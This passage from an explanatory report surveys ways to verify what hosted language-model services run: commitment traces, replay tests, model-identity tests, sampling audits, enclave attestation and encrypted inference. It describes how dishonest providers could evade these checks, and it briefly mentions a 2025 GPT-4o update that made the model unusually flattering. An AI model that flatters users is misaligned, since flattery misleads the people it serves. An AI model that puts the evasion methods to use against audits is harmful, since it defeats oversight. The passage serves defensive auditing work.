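Ordinary commercial gateways, which sell many developers' models through one account, have similar problems. Lin, Wan and colleagues measured ten of them in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) and reported models substituted without notice, lost conversation history and charges that differed from the published prices. In one test, the user states a preference, changes it halfway through a 25-turn conversation and asks the model to recall it at the end. A gateway that secretly drops earlier turns to save money tends to fail.

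Companies that host openly downloadable models are easier to check, because anyone can run the original. The survey *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a mid-2024 audit by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin of nine companies hosting four of Meta's Llama models. The audit found that 11 of the 31 endpoints gave a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had released.

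Some of these differences are probably mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept its software from choosing the most likely next token, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English prompts. The customer gets a worse product whether or not the difference is deliberate, and none of the tests can establish a motive. The studies of closed models also use the developer's own service as the standard for comparison, so they could not have caught a developer that was quietly serving a weaker model itself.

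### Opening a committed trace at random

Anchuri and colleagues proposed checking a small random part of the calculation instead of proving all of it. A neural network consists of units called neurons, and each neuron produces a number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before. The full list of activations for one input is the trace. The check has five steps:

1. Someone the customer trusts publishes a Merkle root of the approved model's weights.
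2. With each answer, the operator sends a Merkle root of the trace.
3. The customer replies with a random number. It selects one neuron in the output layer, then one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
4. For each neuron on this path, the operator opens its activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them.
5. The customer recalculates each activation on the path and compares it with the committed one.

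Suppose a neuron receives 2, 0 and 5, with weights 1, 4 and −0.2. The weighted sum is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, and ReLU leaves it at 1. If the committed trace lists 3 as the neuron's output, the operator fails the check.

A path always includes the late layers, where models differ most, and ends at the input, which the operator cannot change. A simpler test would check neurons picked from anywhere in the network, but many of those checks would pass even if the operator ran a related model instead, because related models calculate nearly the same things in their early layers.

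On one graphics card, committing to a trace of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a zkLLM proof. Checking took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM. The new proof is larger than zkLLM's, at 3.4 megabytes against 183 kilobytes, and it is not zero-knowledge. Based on the sizes Anchuri and colleagues give, each proof exposes roughly 800,000 of the model's seven billion weights. They suggest wrapping a zero-knowledge proof around the path alone, which should still take much less computation than proving the whole calculation, but they have not built this.

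The guarantee is also weaker than soundness. Anchuri and colleagues call it "other-model soundness", which means that if the operator runs a model that behaves substantially differently and commits to that model's true trace, the customer will very probably notice. This rests on an empirical assumption that models with different outputs also differ widely in their internal activations. The researchers tested the assumption on Llama-2-7B and its chat version, whose weights differ by only about 5%. The activations differed measurably in all 32 blocks, by about 0.01 in the first and 0.27 in the last.

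An operator could also forge a trace. In about 3.5 million path checks on forgeries made by numerical optimisation, none came close to passing. But a cleverer forgery could concentrate the false step in one neuron. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a random path would include that neuron with probability 1/4,096. For a 99% chance of catching the forgery, the customer would need about 19,000 paths, and at 3.4 megabytes each the proofs would total about 64 gigabytes. Anchuri and colleagues leave open both full soundness for language models and the security of their test on quantized models, where rounding errors might hide cheating.

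So the test suits a provider that is tempted to save money and would lose a lot if caught. It is less suitable for an insurer that wants to change one particular decision.

The provider has to commit to values from inside the model before it knows which ones the customer will check. Some earlier schemes let the customer request a value after the reply has arrived, so a dishonest provider can serve everyone from a cheaper model and run the advertised one only when somebody asks. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) closes this gap with a smaller trace. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites the model's internal state at each token as a long list of features, nearly all zero. The provider commits to the 32 strongest features for every token before it knows which tokens the customer will open.

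Committing added 18.5% to the running time for single requests but at most 2.1% for batches of 32. The check rejected all 17 attacks that Liu tried, on models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. But it does not prove that the committed features come from the run that produced the reply. A provider could generate the text with a cheap model, then run the advertised model over it to produce the trace. On Liu's equipment this cost 97% as much as honest service, so the provider would save little. The saving could be larger on other equipment, because a model can often process a finished text three to five times as fast as it generates one.

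### Replaying the answer

An auditor who has the weights can run the model again, but floating-point rounding makes runs of the same model give different results. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model was given the same prompt 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and produced 80 different replies. The auditor has to separate this harmless noise from a real change.

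TOPLOC, which Jack Min Ong and colleagues published in 2025, compares activations. The provider sends a compact record of the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer. The auditor runs the prompt and reply through a trusted copy of the model and checks that the values are close enough. Zhou and colleagues credit TOPLOC with detecting changes in precision, but Karvonen and colleagues report that it uses one tolerance for every model and misses small changes such as quantization. They also point out that a provider could write any text, run the right model over it and pass, because TOPLOC doesn't check how the provider chose the words.

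Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of each token. A language model gives every possible next token a score. To pick one, most servers add random noise to the scores and take the highest total. If the provider and the auditor share the seed, the starting number for the random generator, they get identical noise. The total for token *i* is

*zᵢ* = *ℓᵢ* + *T* × *gᵢ*,

where *ℓᵢ* is the model's score, *gᵢ* is the noise and *T* is the temperature, which sets how much the noise counts. Suppose that *T* is 1 and the model gives "approve" a score of 2.0 and "refuse" 1.5, with noise of 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the reply should continue with "refuse". If the provider returned "approve", the auditor records a gap of 0.3. Rounding can tip a near tie and leave a small gap, while a different model will often choose tokens that are far behind. The auditor averages the gaps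 over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the method separated 4-bit copies from the original almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999. (The AUC is the chance that a test scores a random dishonest sample as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A variant that compares compressed activations needed only two tokens. Small changes were harder to detect when the provider and the auditor used different hardware. With different hardware, a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was difficult to tell from honest variation for one Qwen model.

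Replay only requires the provider to use the agreed seed. If a model is openly downloadable, a customer can check it without a seed by setting the temperature to zero. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on companies that host Llama 3.1 8B. But the auditor must have the weights, so the insurer would have to give its secret model to the regulator. The regulator could then replay any decision, but customers would have to trust the regulator's word.

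### Tests an outsider can run alone

Zhou and colleagues assessed 50 defences for hosted models and found that customers need the provider's cooperation to use any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against it. The only defence they assessed against model substitution and false billing that a customer could run alone was model equality testing, the method used in the 2024 audit of Llama hosts.

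The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, collects several replies from each, and asks whether both sets could come from one source. Let *k*(*x*, *y*) measure how alike two texts are, for instance by counting the positions where they have the same character. The test estimates

average *k* within the service's replies + average *k* within the reference replies − 2 × average *k* between the two sets.

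The result should be close to zero if both sets come from the same distribution, and it is positive if the service's replies resemble one another more than they resemble the reference. With about ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, of 77.4% across various kinds of tampering.

Very short answers can also reveal which model produced them. For *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) prompted 165 models in four languages for things like a random number, a favourite colour or the result of a coin flip. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ from model to model. When prompted for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 in all 30 trials, while Claude Sonnet 5 returned 47 most often and Llama 3.3 returned 53 most often. The survey took 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

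The tester verifies an endpoint by comparing its answers with a reference collected from a trusted source. With all 40 combinations of question and language, the equal error rate was 7.3%. At that setting, the test wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine models and accepts 7.3% of impostors. With eight combinations, or about 120 requests, the rate was 10.6%. The test is accurate enough to choose which services to investigate, but even with all 40 combinations, a regulator that tested a hundred honest services would accuse about seven of them.

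Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of companies that supposedly served the same model. In ten pairs, the answers differed more than answers from the most similar unrelated models do. Updated weights, permitted quantization or caching could explain this, and Bruckner presents the results as statistical deviations, not accusations of fraud.

A compressed version of a model is harder to detect than a different model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared pairs of endpoints that offered the same model at different declared precisions. Using only the text, the test separated 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a large Qwen model perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. The AUC was only 0.67 for 8-bit and 4-bit versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, where 0.5 is chance. Different companies ran the two endpoints in each pair, so some of the difference may have come from other settings.

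A provider trying to avoid detection would use a different model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested services that answered one request in ten with another model. This is hard to spot because honest providers also change the text when they choose their own temperatures, penalise repetition or add hidden instructions. The researchers reasoned that such settings affect every reply, while a substitute model produces a few odd replies among normal ones. Their test scores how unlikely each reply is under the claimed model, finds the temperature that best fits the batch, and counts the replies that still stand out.

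With 200 requests and at most 16 cents in charges, the test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints in no more than 6.9% of audits. Model equality testing, adapted to the same conditions, detected no substitution. The authors work for TokenRhythm Technologies and adapted the competing test themselves. But when replies were long, their test almost never detected one close relative, the previous release of the same Qwen model served by its developer. On short replies it caught that substitute 42% of the time but missed 4-bit copies. An endpoint that openly added its own instructions failed 79% to 99% of audits.

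All these tests need a reference. For an open model, the tester can download one. For a closed model, an outsider can check a reseller against the developer's own service, but can check the developer only against its own past answers. Comparing with past answers reveals a change, but not which model the developer was running originally. The tests also cannot verify a bill for reasoning that the customer never sees.

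A provider that recognises the test questions can send just those to the real model. Bruckner's questions are ordinary enough to reword endlessly and mix with normal traffic, which makes them harder, but not impossible, to recognise. With some cooperation from the provider, an auditor can plant a secret signal instead. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, train a model to favour a secret set of words in the reasoning summary that accompanies each answer. The auditor can later look for those words, but if the provider produces the answer and the summary separately, they are evidence only of which model wrote the summary.

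### How many decisions to check

An insurer has a fixed list of decisions, and a regulator can check a random sample of it. Suppose a share *p* of the decisions are improper, meaning that something other than the approved model made them. A randomly drawn decision is proper with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent draws all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 99% chance of finding at least one improper decision, the regulator needs

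(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.01, or *n* ≥ ln 0.01 / ln(1 − *p*).

This gives 4,603 checks if 0.1% of the decisions are improper, 459 if 1% are, and 46,050 if 0.01% are. The number doesn't depend on the length of the list, so 4,603 checks work as well for a hundred million decisions as for a hundred thousand.

With Solberg's system, full proofs for a sample of 4,603 decisions would cost about $295, compared with $64,000 for a million. The insurer can produce the proofs afterwards, as long as it has kept the inputs and committed to the model.

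Less exact checks work badly here. If a check wrongly flagged 1% of proper decisions, the regulator would get about 46 false alarms along with the four or five improper decisions it could expect to find. If a check caught only half of the improper decisions it examined, the regulator would need about 9,200 checks for the same assurance.

The insurer must fix the list of decisions before anyone draws the sample. If it knew the sample first, it could run the approved model on those 4,603 claims, decide all the others as it pleased, and pass. So it first publishes the number of decisions it made that month and a Merkle root of them all. The regulator then draws the sample, and the insurer opens those entries. Any entry the insurer does not open must count as improper, because otherwise it could withhold the bad ones.

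The regulator also has to supply the randomness after seeing the root. Hashing can replace a live challenge in a full proof, because a cheat would need an astronomical number of attempts to get a challenge it could pass. Here, though, a sample chosen by hashing the root would miss every improper decision 1% of the time. The insurer could keep changing a random value in one record and recalculating the root until the sample missed them all, which would take about a hundred attempts on average. Anchuri and colleagues face a similar problem with their path test and have not yet found a secure version that works without a live challenge.

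Sampling protects the public better than it protects any one person. If the insurer overrode the model for one claim in a million, 4,603 checks would have less than a 0.5% chance of finding it. Sampling also can't catch decisions that the insurer left off the list. A customer can find out whether hers was left off by asking for the hashes that connect it to the published root, but she has to know that the list exists and take the trouble to ask.

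### When the service changes under the same name

Even without a substitution, an audit can go out of date when the provider updates the model. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually flattering, and the company withdrew the update within four days. The model's name stayed the same, so researchers who had tested it a week earlier could not tell whether their results still applied.

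*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) argues that an evaluation is useful only if later readers can determine which system it describes. They usually can for ordinary software, because a hash or an exact version number identifies one fixed file. But a hosted model's name refers to a combination of weights, hidden instructions, filters, search tools, settings and hardware, and the provider can change any of them at any time. Ristea and Mavroudis call a name stable over a given period and group of users if it refers to the same configuration for all those users throughout that period. If the name isn't stable, nobody can tell whether a safety finding, even one that was correct when made, applies to the system running today.

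They tested the most detailed label that OpenAI offered, a code called system_fingerprint that came with each response and was supposed to identify the configuration behind it. Between March and May 2026 they sent the same prompt with the same settings 69,600 times, split evenly among six model names. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no single code accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's responses. Four of the six names included a date and were supposed to refer to a fixed version, but even the most stable of these returned 37 codes.

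OpenAI has not explained exactly what the code covers, and a new code may only mean that the hardware changed. The experiment therefore does not show that the models behaved differently, but it does show that an auditor cannot use the code to confirm that a service is unchanged. It also weakens one of the signals Lin and colleagues used on gateways, a changed code, which they took to mean that the model might have been switched.

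Substitution tests don't help much with detecting gradual change, because their designers try to make them insensitive to small differences in how honest companies run a model, and an auditor would need to detect some of those differences. A provider that knew the test could also adjust its updated system to give the old answers to the expected questions.

Commitments and attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what it has loaded, are firmer solutions. If the regulator signs a commitment to the insurer's weights, any change to the weights requires a new signature. But the insurer could still alter the instructions, the filters or the threshold for refusing a claim, so the commitment has to cover those as well. Every routine update would then invalidate the approval, and someone would have to decide which changes need a new audit.

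## Attested hardware and encrypted computation

With suitable hardware, the insurer can give evidence about its whole program, including the instructions, filters and thresholds around the model. It runs the program in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a hardware-isolated area of a processor that protects running code and data from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and keeps out even the operating system. It can also sign an attestation of the code loaded in the enclave.

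### How a server shows what it is running

Suppose the customer submits her claim through an app. Before the app sends the claim, it and the insurer's server go through these steps:

1. As the enclave starts, the processor hashes each piece of software before running it, from the firmware up to the claims program. It combines the hashes in a chain, *m*ₙ = H(*m*ₙ₋₁, H(piece *n*)). The last value, called the measurement, depends on every piece and on their order.
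2. The program hashes the model's weights as it loads them. It also creates a new pair of keys, and the secret one never leaves the enclave.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, the hash of the weights, the new public key and a random number from the app. It uses a signing key that software cannot extract from the chip. The random number stops the insurer from reusing an old report.
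4. The app checks the signature, along with a certificate from the chip's manufacturer confirming that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. It then looks up the measurement and the hash of the weights in a public log of approved versions.
5. If everything matches, the app encrypts the claim with the public key from the report and sends it.

The key in the report ensures that only the enclave that produced the report can read the claim. Without it, the insurer could forward a genuine report from one server and process the claim on another. Engineers can build the same check into TLS, the protocol that protects web connections.

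*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies attestation to the review of grant applications. It treats a successful check as evidence that a genuine enclave started with approved software. The strength of that evidence depends on the hardware, how current the list of approved software is, and the manufacturer's systems for certifying chips.

The list in step 4 is a transparency log, a public record that its keeper can add to but cannot alter unnoticed. The keeper stores the approved versions in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. After adding a version, the keeper publishes a new root and a few hashes showing that the new tree still contains everything in the old one. If the keeper had edited or deleted an entry, those hashes would not match.

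The keeper could still maintain one log for researchers and another, listing a rogue version, for a single customer. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) explains that detecting this usually requires either readers who compare the roots they have received or independent witnesses. A log also contains only hashes, so somebody has to publish the software behind each hash and somebody else has to read it.

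### Whom to trust, and what it costs

Enclaves can separate the party that runs a chip from the one that secures it and the one that controls the data, as the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. The customer has to trust more than one of these parties:

- The chip maker certifies the signing keys. Anyone who obtained a certified key outside a chip could sign reports about software that never ran.
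- The publisher of the code decides what the approved program does. A program that copied every claim into a marketing database would have a perfectly good measurement.
- Anyone with physical access to the server may be able to attack the hardware.

A proof of inference does not require this trust for its central claim, because the insurer could not prove a false output even if it owned every machine involved. But attestation adds far less overhead. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4 to 8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100 graphics processors, and the loss shrank as the inputs and batches grew. On Intel processors running Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, enclaves reduced throughput by less than 10% and added less than 20% to the response time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Confidential.ai, 2026) reports a loss of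 1 to 3% on Nvidia's newer B200 with careful configuration and 30 to 40% with standard software.

At the H100 rate, a server that handles 100 requests a minute would handle 92 to 96 in an enclave. If it had to prove each answer with Solberg's system, it would handle about two a minute. The enclave can also run the ordinary floating-point model, so the insurer doesn't have to convert it to integers. The enclave also keeps the claim secret from the insurer's staff, which a proof of inference does not do.

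Few customers can get this evidence from the large model services yet. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to regulate running models, Google Cloud and Amazon both sell enclaves, but their model services, Vertex AI and Bedrock, do not offer attested answers. Anthropic and OpenAI do not document an option for them. The survey estimates that companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator required attested inference.

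Regulators might also want attestation for larger claims, for instance that a developer ran a particular safety test or stayed below a limit on training computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that using enclaves on AI chips for this still needs research and development.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already uses attestation for a consumer service. Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in 2024, handles requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs that are too demanding for the device itself. The model has to read the request, so Apple could not simply encrypt it from end to end as it does with messages. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's description of the design, sets five requirements:

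- Stateless computation: the servers use personal data only to answer the request, and keep none of it afterwards.
- Enforceable guarantees: the protections rest on technical limits that researchers can analyse.
- No privileged runtime access: Apple's engineers cannot bypass the protections, even to fix an outage.
- Non-targetability: an attacker cannot go after one chosen user without attempting a broad attack on the whole system.
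- Verifiable transparency: researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers run the same software they inspected.

To meet them, Apple left remote login and general-purpose logging out of the servers' software. A security processor in each server creates new disk encryption keys at every restart and does not save them, so nobody can read what the server wrote before the restart. An independent company relays the requests and hides the user's internet address. The user's device encrypts each request for only a few servers, and the system that picks those servers gets no information identifying the user.

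Apple records the measurement of every production release in an append-only log. Before sending a request, a device checks each server's attestation against this log and encrypts the request only for servers whose software is listed. Apple therefore cannot run an unlisted version on users' requests unless it also changes the software on their devices. It can list a harmful version, but the entry would be permanent evidence. Apple promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of listing it, or sooner if the related updates came out first, so a harmful release could run for weeks before anyone outside Apple could examine it.

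In the original design of Private Cloud Compute, Apple made the chips, wrote the code and ran the servers, so it held nearly all the roles that enclaves can separate. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security company, praised the design but noted that attestation gave users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys".

In June 2026 Apple announced that it would also run some requests in Google's data centres, on Nvidia graphics processors and Intel processors, with Google's Titan security chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the five requirements. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation now relies on at least two roots of trust (the hardware and key at the start of a chain of signatures) from independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. The software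 that manages the machines is open source, according to Google's account of the project, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026).

Under this arrangement, Google holds the machines and only Apple approves the code that runs on them, so neither company fills every role. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

### What outsiders could check

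In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (WiSec 2026), Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues tested how far outsiders can verify Apple's promises. They reverse-engineered the software on a Mac and a research iPhone and watched how it communicated with the service. The devices followed the published protocol, with some deviations in how they and Apple's servers handled access tokens.

A device first obtains a long-lived token showing that it may use the service. It exchanges this anonymously for a batch of one-time tokens and attaches one to each request. The researchers found that:

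- Apple calculates part of each one-time token from the long-lived token and a random value. Someone with both tokens and the random value could tell which requests came from the same device. Only the server that processes the request receives all three.
- A one-time token worked between two and five times.
- Tokens copied from another Mac worked, although Apple's documentation says that the service checks whether the two kinds of token belong together.
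- The servers accepted a long-lived token with its signature blanked out, although Apple's published source code contains a check for that signature.

Most of these are weaknesses in how Apple limits access to the service, and they don't expose what anyone typed. The linkable tokens affect privacy only if someone gains access to the data inside a server. The missing signature check is more worrying for verification, because a researcher who relied on the source code would have reached the wrong conclusion about what the servers do.

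Attestation does not solve that problem, because the log contains measurements of compiled programs. Apple publishes only part of the source code, and its builds are not reproducible, so outsiders cannot compile the source and get the program whose measurement is in the log. They have to work out what the compiled program does without the help of function names. Apple acknowledged the findings and clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

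Testing the model was harder. Apple offers no chatbot or programming interface for the service, so Dittmar and colleagues had to switch off security protections on a laboratory Mac and build their own interface. Apple also limits how many requests a device can make, so they used more than 60 long-lived tokens to send over 40,000 requests in about 20 hours of testing.

With the prompting method Apple reported in 2024, the model scored somewhat below Apple's published figure on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The researchers could not tell how much of the gap came from different settings and how much from a different model. They also gave the model identical job applications under names associated with different ethnic groups. It refused to choose between them, and when forced to, it always picked the first one listed. This test showed no sign of bias based on names, but a model can still discriminate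 through details such as schools and addresses.

Researchers could check privacy by comparing what the devices did with published programs, a log and a documented protocol. Apple's attestation did not help them assess accuracy or bias, for which they had only the system's answers. An insurer could likewise attest that it runs a particular claims model without giving anyone a way to test whether the model is fair.

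Even when it is used to protect privacy, an attestation identifies a program without showing how it behaves. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) demonstrated this with a small simulation of an Apple feature that certifies iPhone photographs as genuine, which requires Private Cloud Compute to process the raw picture. The researchers wrote two programs and put both in the approved log. For 27 photographs, both programs passed the user's checks and returned identical files, but one also kept about 48 kilobytes of data calculated from each picture, of the kind used to train models. From that data, the researchers could reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version of the picture almost perfectly.

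The experiment did not involve Apple's servers and is not evidence that Apple keeps pictures. Anyone who read the second program could have found the extra code, so a user who relies on the log is relying on somebody having read each release carefully.

### Running the audit inside an enclave

An enclave can also run the regulator's test, and so give the kind of evidence about quality that Apple's attestation lacks. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype at the University of Cambridge. Their design has three stages:

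1. The model's provider can load its full model into an enclave, which makes a compressed copy. The enclave attests that this copy came from that model.
2. The auditor loads encrypted test code and test data into a fresh enclave, and the provider loads the encrypted model. Neither side sees what the other has loaded. The enclave runs the test, publishes a single overall result in a transparency log, and attests which model and which test produced it.
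3. A user sends an encrypted prompt to an enclave running the model. With the answer, she receives an attestation that ties together the model, her prompt, the answer and the audit result.

The customer would get much the same package as in Luck and colleagues' scheme, but with a hardware signature in place of the zero-knowledge proofs. She could later show the attestation to a regulator or a court.

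The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compressed to 4 bits to save memory. The researchers ran 500 prompts from each of three tests: MMLU, a news summarisation test, and a set of real conversations that checks for toxic replies. In the enclave, the model answered 51.4% of the MMLU questions correctly, compared with 52.6% on the same number of processor cores without an enclave. An uncompressed copy on a graphics processor scored 58.9%. The model gave toxic replies to 2.4% of prompts in the enclave, compared with 2.6% for the uncompressed copy.

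So the enclave made little difference to the results, but the prototype was slow and expensive. It processed 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the graphics processor. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of cores without one, and 12 cents on the graphics processor. The enclave therefore raised the cost by a factor of about 2.2. The other factor of 21.7 came from running the model on an ordinary processor, because Nitro Enclaves could not use a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expected a graphics processor with enclave support to reduce the overhead to about five times. The measurements on Nvidia's hardware suggest that it could be much lower.

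The design weakens the audit by letting the provider test the compressed copy and then serve the full model to users. The attestation shows that the copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. Their MMLU scores differed by more than seven points, though some of the gap came from other settings. The result would mean more to the insurer's customer if the regulator tested the version that decides the claims.

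### When the operator owns the machine

*TEE.fail*, published in October 2025 by Georgia Tech and Purdue University researchers, showed that an attacker with physical access and cheap equipment can defeat the attestation of current servers.

Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope. Intel restates this position in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025). In a similar notice, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD adds that it does not plan to provide mitigations.

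This position is easier to accept when a bank rents a server from a large cloud company, because few people can get near the machine and the bank mainly wants protection from other tenants, hackers and administrators who log in remotely. It is much harder to accept when the insurer owns the server, because the insurer is the party being checked and has unlimited physical access. If the insurer could forge reports, it could attest to the approved model while running another, and every check in the customer's app would succeed. Schneier makes a similar objection to the makers, calling physical access "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

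One of two possible defenses in Apple's extension to Google Cloud is to require attestations from two independent vendors, so that an attacker has to defeat both. This works well against a flaw in one vendor's product or a dishonest employee there, but less well against someone who can open the server and reach both chips. Schnabl and colleagues point out that if a provider runs the same audit on several kinds of enclave, outside parties can choose which attestation to trust, but one broken enclave is enough to leak the model and the test data.

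The other defence is the ledger of hardware. An attacker could buy a genuine server, tamper with it in private and use it to sign false reports. If the customer's app accepts reports only from machines in the ledger, it will reject reports from that server, which isn't listed. The ledger does not help if somebody tampers with a listed machine after installation.

The data centres that house the machines must also be secure. Apple takes high-resolution images of the components of its own servers, seals each server and activates a tamper switch. When the servers reach the data centre, several Apple teams check them again while an outside observer watches. The accounting firm EY examined how Apple prepares and certifies these servers, and concluded in June 2026 that the controls had been effective for the twelve months to the end of April. Most iPhone owners must agree not to rely on EY's report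 before they can read it. EY did not examine physical security at Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, the three companies that house some of the servers, and it gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services.

Apple's random routing should also prevent an attacker who breaks into one server from steering a chosen person's requests to it. The insurer's customers would not get this protection, because the insurer needs to know whose claim it is deciding and could send that claim to a doctored machine.

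The insurer's best answer is probably to give up physical access to the servers. It could rent them from a company with no stake in its claims and let the regulator inspect the site. Cheating would then require help from somebody at that company. The regulator could also ask for full proofs of inference on a random sample of decisions, as long as the insurer used a model whose inference it could prove. The insurer could then use attestation for every claim, with a few percent of overhead. If it had forged attestation reports to change many decisions, the sample would probably expose it.

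### Computing on data the operator cannot read

An enclave has to decrypt the claim before the model can use it, so a broken enclave exposes the claim. Other cryptographic methods compute on data that the operator never sees. They limit the operator differently, by preventing it from keeping, selling or studying records it can't read.

With fully homomorphic encryption, the customer encrypts her data, the server runs the model on the encrypted data, and only she can decrypt the answer. Craig Gentry published the first such scheme in 2009. A later scheme by Gentry, Marten van Dijk, Shai Halevi and Vinod Vaikuntanathan is simple enough to try with small numbers, although real keys are much longer.

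Let the secret key be 101. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, the customer adds a small even number and a multiple of 101. She could encrypt 1 as 1 + 6 + 7 × 101 = 714, and 0 as 0 + 4 + 4 × 101 = 408. To decrypt, she divides by 101 and looks at the remainder. An odd remainder means 1, and an even one means 0. The server does not know the key, but it can still calculate:

- 714 + 408 = 1,122, which leaves a remainder of 11. That is odd, so the answer is 1, and 1 + 0 = 1.
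- 714 × 408 = 291,312, which leaves a remainder of 28. That is even, so the answer is 0, and 1 × 0 = 0.

The remainders, which cryptographers call noise, grow with each multiplication. If the server multiplies the last result by 714 again, the noise becomes 28 × 7 = 196. That exceeds 101, so the remainder is 95, and the customer decrypts a 1 where the right answer is 0. Before the noise gets that large, the server must refresh the encrypted number with a slow operation called bootstrapping. Current systems for language models use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into each encrypted value and calculates approximately, but they still need bootstrapping.

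Researchers have made encrypted inference much faster. An earlier system, THOR, took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base, a small language model that classifies text, on an A100 graphics processor. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut this to 24.6 seconds on the same type of processor. Large models that write text are still very slow to run under encryption (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026, *Cachemir*; Kanpak and Unat, 2026, *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*).

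| System | Task on encrypted data | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurboFHE (November 2026) | BERT-Base processes one text | One H100 | 15.0 seconds |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B reads a 128-token prompt | One H100 | 94.5 seconds |
| TurboFHE | Llama-3-8B reads a 128-token prompt | Eight H100s | 25.3 seconds |
| Cachemir (February 2026) | Llama-3-8B writes one token | GPU | Under 100 seconds |
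| Kanpak and Unat (October 2026) | GPT-2 small writes one token | One H100 | 544 seconds |

At 100 seconds per token, a reply of 100 tokens would take nearly three hours. The graphics processor in the Cambridge experiment, running a similar model without encryption, could have generated it in half a second. Kanpak and Unat's system needs 1,072 bootstraps for each token. Their server also chooses each next token under encryption, so the customer can send the prompt and disconnect until the reply is ready. Earlier systems required her computer to take part after every token.

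A claims decision may need only one pass through a small classifier. An insurer with such a model could already use homomorphic encryption, because fifteen seconds per decision would be acceptable.

Secure multi-party computation divides the data among several organisations instead. Suppose two servers need to add 30 and 12 without either learning these numbers. The customer uses remainders after division by 101, so she can split 30 into 77 and 54, and 12 into 90 and 23. She gives 77 and 90 to one server, and 54 and 23 to the other. Each server's numbers look random on their own. The servers add their numbers and get remainders of 66 and 77. Together these make 143, which leaves a remainder of 42.

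Multiplication is harder because the servers have to exchange messages. In 1988, Michael Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson proved that a group can still carry out any calculation this way. The data stays secret as long as all the participants follow the protocol and fewer than half of them pool what they know. If some might break the protocol, the guarantee holds only when fewer than a third are dishonest.

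Yu and colleagues say that, for language models, these systems either need a great deal of communication or depend on a third party that does not collude with the others. PUMA, one of the better-known systems that *FESC* (2026) cites as earlier work on private inference, took about five minutes to produce a single token with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

Neither method, in its usual form, shows that the operator ran the right model. Yu and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol, though it may try to learn more than it should. An insurer that didn't follow it could run a harsher model on the encrypted claim, and the customer would decrypt a refusal without knowing anything was wrong. To rule this out, the insurer would also have to prove that it ran the right model on the encrypted claim, which would add more computation to a calculation already thousands of times slower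 than normal.

Homomorphic encryption also lets only the customer decrypt the answer, but an insurer needs to know whether to pay. The customer would have to send back the decrypted decision with a proof that she had not changed it. The method is better suited to services whose results only the customer needs, such as assessing her symptoms or answering her legal questions.

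## Proofs about how a model was trained

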